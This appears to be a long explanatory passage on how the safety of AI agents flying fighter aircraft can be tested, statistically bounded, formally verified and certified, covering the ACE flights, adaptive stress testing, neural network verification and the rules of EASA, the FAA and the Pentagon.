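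A record can also look clean because the log has too little detail. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total number of errors, a reader can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They find that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The public record of ACE is even less detailed and leaves out the automatic safety trips.

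### What a software change does to old evidence

The formula also assumes that every trial tested the same agent. During the 21 ACE flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. If those changes did not affect safety, all 21 flights count and the limit is 13%. If the last change could have affected safety, only the flights after it count, and the limit after one clean flight is 95%. Judging which limit is closer to the truth requires an argument, beyond the statistics, about what each change could affect, and that argument is especially hard to make after retraining.

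Repairs raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a faulty repair can make software worse by any amount, and that running the repaired version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. They cite evidence that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

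Five safe retrained versions in a row are hardly enough reason to skip testing the sixth. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%, and this figure applies only if the sixth retraining resembles the others.

Discarding all the old evidence would also be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor may keep. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a winter without failures and now faces summer traffic in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much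 as about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. The discount for a retrained agent would probably be larger. Weather and traffic statistics can support the belief that summer is no worse, but there is no comparable evidence that an agent's new weights are at least as good as its old ones.

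### The 1993 arguments

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that software is as reliable as the most critical uses require. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years.

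Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways round this. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, but the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later one takes longer to find.

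The second is redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, two versions have to fail together to cause harm. If each version failed independently at a rate of one in a million, joint failures would be extremely rare. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. People find the same parts of a problem difficult. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would also take as long as testing the whole system.

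Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. For an assessor with no prior opinion, they calculate the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An agent that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. It would need a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

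How far this applies to a fighter depends on its target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers also have to protect the crew from the enemy. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would take decades of fleet time at most, which is expensive but possible for a fighter. But the software would have to stay unchanged throughout, and developers who update their agents between flights don't plan to freeze them for ten years.

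Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What a tester can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence science laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

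### Counting what was known before the test

The most direct reply to the 1993 arguments is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an assessor who initially gives the system a 50% chance of running for b hours without failing will, after t₀ hours of testing without a failure, give it a 50% chance of running for another b + t₀ hours.

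A clean test adds little to a strong prior belief. If a system must have even odds of running a million hours without failure, and there is money for only a thousand hours of testing, the assessor must believe before testing that it has even odds of lasting 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept such a belief if it has a scientific foundation, but they doubt that software developers can usually provide one.

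Later work asks for less than a complete prior. In the conservative Bayesian inference that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000". The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the least favourable case puts 80% of the belief at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After n clean trials, the probability that the agent meets the target is

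0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 1,730 trials, compared with about 3,000 under the simple formula. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 830. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount if the assessor's initial confidence is fairly high.

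However, an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no trials. The method makes the role of prior belief visible but does not show whether that belief is justified. For a learned agent, much of the initial confidence would have to come from simulation, which has its own weaknesses, or from an override that engineers have tested separately.

### Dividing the burden with an override

An override changes what the agent itself has to show. Suppose the target is one collision with the ground per 100,000 hours, and a collision requires both a dangerous command from the agent and a failure of the override. The 1,670 clean pull-ups of Auto GCAS put its failure rate below 0.18% per pull-up. The agent could then give a dangerous command once in about 180 hours and still meet the target, and showing that would take about 540 clean hours instead of 300,000. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the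 confidence that both hold is at least 90%.)

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend building AI systems on this principle. They consider testing insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, and they think the inner workings of neural networks are too opaque to supply the missing evidence. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can understand thoroughly.

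The calculation multiplies two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli attacked this assumption. Suppose the agent and the override share a navigation unit, and once in 10,000 hours it reports a height that is far too great while the aircraft is low. The agent then dives too low, and the override does not act because the reported height is safe. The collision rate is at least one in 10,000 hours, ten times the target, however well each part did in its own tests. A 540-hour test would have only about a 5% chance of including such an event.

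The 0.18% figure also comes from flights with human pilots, so testers would need to measure it again from the attitudes the agent gets into. Bloomfield and Rushby add that many overrides themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings. An override that must recognise an unlisted aircraft from a camera image is no longer the simple part of the system.

### What a billion simulated fights can show

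Simulation can provide enough runs to bound a very low collision rate, but only the rate in the simulator. A billion simulated fights without a collision would put that rate below three in a billion. More runs bring the estimate closer to the simulator's rate, which may differ from the real one.

Suppose an agent's true rate is 100 near-collisions per million fights, but the simulator leaves out radar dropouts and produces only one per million. The table shows typical results.

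| Simulated fights | Near-collisions seen | Estimated rate per million, with 95% range | Real rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 (0.03 to 5.6) | 100 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 (0.81 to 1.22) | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 (0.94 to 1.06) | 100 |

As tests get larger, the range shrinks but the error stays the same, so the largest test gives a precise figure that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. With a learned agent, the error will tend to make the agent look safer than it is, because training favours manoeuvres that the simulator makes too easy. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but argue that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct.

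Even a few real flights can help if testers compare measurements with the simulator's predictions instead of counting failures. In the example above, 21 flights would have about a 0.2% chance of including a near-collision, so a count would almost certainly miss the fault. But if the simulator predicts that a jet will lose 600 ft in a recovery and the real jet loses 800 ft, one flight is enough to show that the simulator is wrong. The ACAS X developers used their 279 encounters this way. Such comparisons cover only the manoeuvres that someone has flown, and the rare situations that matter most are usually too dangerous to fly on purpose.

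### Searching for the likeliest collision

Most runs in random simulation are also fights in which nothing happens. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead uses reinforcement learning to look for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the learner controls the surroundings, such as the wind or what other pilots do, rather than the aircraft under test. It receives a reward for causing trouble in plausible ways.

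At each step the learner's reward is log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x that it chose. The learner gets a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it gets a penalty proportional to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so it can learn from how close the run came to failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failed run with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

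Two ten-step runs might both end in a collision. In the first, another pilot makes nine ordinary moves with a probability of 0.5 each and one wild swerve with a probability of one in a million. The natural logs of these probabilities add up to −20.1. In the second, the pilot makes ten slightly unusual moves with a probability of 0.2 each, for a total of −16.1. The learner ranks the second run higher, which is about fifty times more likely and is also more useful to an engineer.

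Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X supplied by the Federal Aviation Administration as finished programs, without access to their internal state. The learner therefore chose only the random seeds that determined what happened in the simulator. Repeating the same seeds reproduced the same near miss. Testers could use the same method on a neural network, since the search does not depend on knowing how the system works.

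The main experiment searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. Each search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds, in one-second steps. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction from ACAS X, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later change. A near miss meant that the aircraft came within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

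The search found near misses in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a second experiment, with three aircraft converging on one point, it found them in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

In several near misses, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages between the systems led all three to follow the same climb rate, and they closed in without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

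The search looked for the worst plausible outcome of every encounter, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In about six million randomly simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-miss probability of about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of the 18%. The probability of the path that AST returns isn't a failure rate either. AST finds the peak of the distribution of failures, as *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) explains. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion, a million other paths that are almost as likely could add up to about one in a thousand.

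Testers who need to estimate a failure rate can use importance sampling, which the review of collision avoidance systems also describes. They might make a rare gust a thousand times more common in the simulator, then count each resulting collision as a thousandth of a collision. This gives an unbiased estimate of the collision rate from far fewer runs, but the estimate applies only to the simulator.

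A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near miss was impossible or the search had missed one. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, add that AST misses very sparse failures and tends to return ones similar to those it has already found. A failed search therefore gives some indication of the effort spent, but no formula like 3/n turns it into a limit on the failure rate.

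AST may be most useful after an agent has changed. Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace, in 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near miss with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, 39 led to a near miss only with TCAS. ACAS X was safer overall but still had weaknesses, partly because it gives its alerts later. A developer could compare a retrained agent with its predecessor in the same way and find some of the faults introduced by retraining before the new agent is flown.

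The review lists later uses of AST on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. It lists no military uses, and none seems to be public. The expertise was available, since four of the eight researchers on the ACAS X study worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which later built the arena for the AlphaDogfight Trials. In an AST test of a dogfighting agent, the learner would control the opponent and try to bring the two aircraft within 500 ft of each other.

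It is hard to decide which of the opponent's moves are likely. For civil traffic, Lee and colleagues had a model based on a large body of radar data, but no such data exist for enemy pilots facing an AI agent. An opponent who is willing to ram can cause a collision that no agent could avoid, so if the model of the opponent makes ramming too likely, the search will keep returning collisions of that kind. If the model allows only the restrained flying of a training exercise, the search will miss the dangers that the flight tests missed.

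## What formal proof covers and what officials accept without it

When testers search for collisions and find none, they cannot tell whether collisions are impossible or the search missed them. A proof could settle the question, at least for the model it covers. Researchers can now prove many properties of a neural network on its own, even one with millions of weights. But proofs about a network steering an aircraft are still limited to simple cases, so officials have had to decide what other evidence to accept.

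### Following every flight at once

Reachability analysis computes every state that an aircraft could enter from a given set of starting states. Suppose an agent is levelling off above an altitude floor. Its height above the floor, h, is between 800 and 1,000 ft at the start. Each second the agent descends by a tenth of its height above 500 ft, and turbulence moves the jet up or down by at most 20 ft. The height one second later is

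h − 0.1(h − 500) + w = 0.9h + 50 + w, with −20 ≤ w ≤ 20.

After one second, the jet's lowest possible height above the floor is 0.9 × 800 + 50 − 20 = 750 ft and its highest is 970 ft. Repeating the calculation from that range gives 705 to 943 ft after two seconds. A jet at 300 ft or higher cannot be below 300 ft at the next step, because the lowest possible result from 300 ft is 0.9 × 300 + 50 − 20 = 300 ft. This proves something that no number of test flights could establish, which is that the jet will stay at least 300 ft above the floor for as long as it flies, provided the turbulence stays within its limits.

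With a neural network as the agent, the calculation is much harder. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) writes the general problem as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)),

where x is the state, π is the agent and f describes how the aircraft responds. An exact solution often takes too long to compute. Many verifiers therefore calculate a range that certainly contains every possible state but may also contain impossible ones.

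In the example, such a verifier might calculate that the agent descends by 30 to 50 ft in the first second and apply that range to every height. This allows a jet at 800 ft to descend by 50 ft, which the agent does only at 1,000 ft. The calculated heights are then 730 to 990 ft instead of 750 to 970 ft. The excess grows with every step, and after eleven seconds the calculated range extends below the floor, although the real jet never gets within 300 ft of it. A verifier like this is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe system, but incomplete, because it can fail to certify a safe one.

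Cutting the starting range into smaller pieces and following each one separately reduces the excess, but the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 10 pieces for one variable and 10 quadrillion for sixteen.

Such calculations usually cover only a short period. Baheri and colleagues give 5 to 20 seconds as typical for predicting an aircraft's possible paths. Twenty seconds is long enough to cover a pull-up, but a dogfight lasts longer. Baheri and colleagues consider the method too slow to run in flight, so they propose doing the calculation beforehand and storing the results in tables that a monitor can look up.

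### The F-16 as a test problem

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a test problem with 16 variables for designers of verification tools. Thirteen describe the aircraft and its engine, and three belong to the flight controller. Earlier proofs had often treated an aircraft as a moving point.

The problem has three versions. The easiest has two variables and tests whether the engine brings the jet to a chosen speed within a minute. The second has seven and covers climbing and descending without turning, with the load factor between −2 and 9 g. The hardest uses all sixteen variables. The jet starts at 3,600 ft, banked at 45° with its nose 72° below the horizon, and has to roll level and pull up at 5 g to avoid hitting the ground.

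At the starting speed of 540 ft per second, the formula for height lost in a pull-up gives about 1,440 ft. The jet also falls more than 500 ft in every second before the pull begins, which leaves about four seconds for the roll and a built-in delay. One simulation can check one such dive, but a proof has to cover every dive in a range of heights, bank angles and nose angles. Some versions of the problem also let the centre of gravity move by up to 25%, or make the figures for aerodynamic forces wrong by 40% or more. Those versions look more relevant to real aircraft since the crash of the YFQ-42A, whose autopilot had miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity.

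The mathematics is difficult even without AI, because the equations have sudden bends where the aerodynamic forces come from wind-tunnel tables and where the afterburner lights at 70% throttle and changes the engine's behaviour. Heidlauf and colleagues supplied simulation code and pass-or-fail conditions, but no proof. Their recovery logic is unconnected to the real Auto GCAS code and contains no neural network, so a proof would be a step towards verifying a learned agent, but not an example of it.

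### Bounding what a network can output

Verifying a neural network by itself is easier, because the verifier only has to check one decision at a time. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *Prophecy* (2025) lists its five possible outputs: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The network gives each output a score, and the system chooses the output with the lowest score. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

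A toy version shows how verification works. Let x be the distance to the intruder in miles, and let y be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for turning away. The required property is that y stays above zero whenever x is between 0 and 2, so that the system never chooses "clear of conflict" that close to another aircraft. Suppose the network calculates

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1.5 − x).

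Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which outputs zero when the sum inside it is negative. Over the whole range, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1.5. Adding the two minimums shows only that y is at least zero, which is not quite enough.

The verifier then splits the range at each point where a neuron switches on or off. Below 1 mile, the first neuron is off and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. Between 1 and 1.5 miles, both neurons are on and y is exactly 0.5. Beyond 1.5 miles, the second neuron is off and y = x − 1, which is also at least 0.5. So the property holds at every distance in the range, including untested ones.

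Two neurons produced three cases here. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by bounding large groups of cases together and splitting a group only where the bounds are too loose.

In the original work on ACAS Xu, some checks took seconds, others took days and a few never finished. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 verified safety properties, such as that the system issues no alert when an intruder is far away and much slower. They also explain why these properties do not prove that aircraft will not collide. A collision results from a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so every advisory could satisfy its own property and the sequence could still end in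 a collision.

### How far the methods had got by 2026

An annual competition measures progress on problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller entries, and the largest network has 138 million parameters.

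A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because checks on large networks tend to cover much smaller regions of input. Checks on image-recognition networks usually test whether tiny changes to one picture can ever change its label. For one set of networks, each pixel's brightness could change by at most 2 steps out of 255. The most accurate of these networks labelled 85% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60% as both correct and immune to such changes. Across six networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A camera that identifies targets would face fog, camouflage and unfamiliar aircraft, which change a picture far more than these checks allow.

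Some properties are false in part of the region, so the size of that part matters. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output. One method in its comparison timed out on every ACAS Xu case, so even these small networks are still hard to verify when the answer must be a probability rather than yes or no.

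Verification tools also make mistakes. The competition's organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-place tool as wrong or lacking a required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could therefore fail on the aircraft's processor, just as small rounding differences reversed the outcomes of some of Pope and colleagues' simulated dogfights.

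These methods can handle far less when the network controls a moving vehicle. In one group of competition problems, tools must determine whether a network and the equations of motion together stay safe from every allowed state. These problems have two to six variables, compared with sixteen for the F-16 and more for two aircraft fighting. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the standard problems of this kind, which include a pendulum, a quadcopter and a docking spacecraft, as limited to simple equations and fairly small networks. No tool had verified the docking problem, although Hamilton and colleagues had trained agents on simulated docking in 2022. A dogfight adds an opponent trying to make the agent fail.

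### A test turned into a proof

Proofs about ordinary software have meanwhile come to require much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude, in work with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

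A fuzz test runs a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, describes an Anthropic project that automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proof covers all of those inputs, while the fuzz test had tried only a sample.

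The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program, the Rocq Prover, checks every step. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer in libexpat, a widely used library.

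Two limits matter to anyone who wants to apply this to aircraft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover 239 specific entry points into the libraries, running on a mathematical model of a processor and of the Linux operating system. The guarantees also establish only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library that always returns the wrong answer could satisfy them.

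Even so, formal proof could help flight software a great deal. An override is ordinary code that compares measurements with limits, and if that code crashes, the agent flies unguarded. The Have Leash analysts worried that a filter might mix up feet per second and knots, or finish its calculation too late. Engineers could state both requirements formally and prove that the code meets them, although a proof about timing also needs a model of the processor's speed.

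Proofs that take little work to produce would also help when software changes between flights, as it did throughout ACE. A proof covers only the version it was written for, but if a machine can write a new proof overnight, engineers can verify the new version before it flies.

None of this covers the learned agent's behavior, because a proof that its code never crashes doesn't show what the weights will make the aircraft do. AI is also helping to verify the networks themselves. Claude, directed by two researchers over two months, did most of the work on a tool that settled 3,108 checks and came second in the 2026 competition. The tool still checks the network only in isolation.

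### What someone has to write down first

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the statement being proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in that conclusion, but it follows from what a proof is. Wayne (2026), who teaches a widely used specification language, makes the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

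Take the rule for using a weapon. In the notation of such languages, an engineer might write

always (fire → permitted and hostile and clear),

which means that at every moment, if the weapon fires, all three conditions on the right are true. A proof can establish this for the software. But "hostile" here is a variable in the computer's memory, which a sensor, another program or a person has set. The proof guarantees that the weapon never fires while the variable is false. It cannot guarantee that the variable is false when the aircraft is friendly.

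In 2003, a Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado after its software matched the aircraft's flight path to the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A proof that the software applied its criteria correctly might well have succeeded without revealing that the criteria themselves were too broad.

The rules differ in how much of each one a proof could cover.

| Rule | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
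|---|---|---|
| Altitude floor | In the model, the override always recovers in time | Errors in the map, the navigation or the model |
| 500 ft separation | No breach for any opponent moves that the model allows | Moves that it leaves out |
| Clear avenue of fire | No shot while a listed aircraft is in the danger area | Aircraft missing from the list |
| Permission to fire | No weapon release without a valid command | Whether the operator chose the right target |
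| Valid target | No shot unless the software has classified the target as hostile | Whether the classification is right |

Permission to fire is the most promising engagement rule for formal proof. It depends on whether a valid command has arrived and whether anyone has since withdrawn it. Both are facts about messages inside the system, so sensors and enemy behaviour have little effect on them. The Air Force has promised that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft will not release a missile without a human decision, and it could ask the manufacturers to prove that no sequence of events in the software breaks that promise.

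### No route to certification

Certification is the formal approval that an aircraft's design is safe to fly. When the ACE results became public, Valpiani told reporters that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*). The American armed services approve the airworthiness of their own aircraft, so it was the Air Force, not a civilian regulator, that had no agreed way to judge such an agent.

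It could fly the X-62A anyway because it was approving a protected test rather than the agent. The same article mentions a DARPA video that said the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. This is a stronger claim than the official statements about the safety switch, but the article gives no log or count of near-breaches to support it.

Established standards for aircraft software assume that engineers write down what a program should do and can trace each requirement to lines of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neural networks don't fit these standards. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Standard tests also measure how much of the code they exercise, to make sure no part goes unexamined. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single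 test case can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

### How civil regulators proceed

The two main civil regulators both started with applications that can do little harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept machine learning only outside its two highest criticality levels, and only if developers trained the system on examples labelled with the correct answers (supervised learning) and finished training before use. Reinforcement learning, which most dogfighting agents use, is not yet fully covered. An agent that flies a fighter would meet neither the criticality condition nor the training condition.

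EASA also refuses to lower the requirements for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. This is stricter than the reasoning behind the X-62A tests. A developer could still argue that an override reduces the harm an agent can do, but would have to show this for the particular system.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approaches AI safety one application at a time. Its first trial with Collins Aerospace concerned a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it because a mistake would have only minor consequences. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would count, including the conditions in which the network may operate, the origin of its training data and its test results. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI" and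 proposes to learn from such low-risk cases.

The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Initial approvals are for learned AI. Military test teams can retrain an agent the same day, but under this approach each retrained version would need its own evidence.

Research for the FAA has begun to look at more dangerous uses. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) constructed a safety argument for an imaginary system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. They assigned it the highest level of criticality for the research. They had to show intent, meaning that the written requirements describe what people need; correctness, meaning that the system meets those requirements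 in the conditions it will encounter; and innocuity, meaning that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm.

Formal proof is best at showing correctness. The Patriot criteria lacked a different property, intent, which no calculation can supply. Paul and colleagues also conclude that analysing a neural network in isolation is not enough for critical uses, which would rule out relying on the kind of result the verification competition measures. Their method so far covers only supervised learning, and their report is not FAA policy.

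### The Pentagon's rules and its reviewers

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Developers have to verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive uses "verify" in its ordinary engineering sense and does not require mathematical proof. It also sets no maximum failure rate. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers have to check again that its safety features work.

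The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that engages only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no such review. The Air Force's description of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft seems to put them in that class. How much scrutiny they receive may therefore depend on how much the software does after an operator approves an attack. The Air Force has not made public how much it does.

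Rules like these rely on people who can carry out the tests and judge the results. In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended making one senior official responsible for it. The Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and went beyond what the law required.

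A smaller office can still set priorities, and the services do much of their own testing. But the services also want the aircraft they test, so an independent office is most useful when its findings are unwelcome. Agents that change every few weeks will give such an office more to review than a missile system that changes every few years.

### How much risk to accept

One argument for fielding uncrewed aircraft sooner is that a looser safety standard takes much less time to test. A hundred uncrewed fighters, each flying 300 hours a year, would need ten years to show that they crash less than once in 100,000 hours, but only five weeks to show that they crash less than once in 1,000. At one crash per 1,000 hours, the fleet would lose thirty aircraft a year. That is a lot, but nobody is on board, and an air force at war might accept those losses rather than send pilots on the same missions or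 wait a decade for the aircraft.

Waiting for a proof could take longer still, given the ten-year lag Hobbs describes, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard current proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. Meanwhile, flying is one of the best ways to find faults. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, recommends testing AI with the method that made flight testing safer. Testers start with the conditions they understand best and move towards the limits in small steps. Operators may then use only the part of the envelope that the tests have covered. He adds that an AI system's envelope has many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may shift as the system learns, so testers have to keep checking it.

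Low loss rates are a much less persuasive reason to accept risk when testing weapons. An air force that loses an uncrewed fighter on a test range lost its own aircraft and had accepted that risk, but the victims of a weapon that hits the wrong aircraft had not. Patriot's friendly-fire losses per flight in the 2003 Iraq war might look tolerable in a table of aircraft losses, but three airmen died. Accepting risk in order to learn also works only if someone acts on the test results, and before that war nobody had properly fixed the known faults in friend-or-foe identification.

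O'Connor observes that software companies can "move fast and break things" partly because their failures have rarely killed anyone. An uncrewed fighter that fails over an empty range is also unlikely to kill anyone, but one carrying a live missile near other aircraft could. An air force could field an aircraft that might crash once in 1,000 hours and still insist on a proof that its software cannot release a missile without an operator's command.
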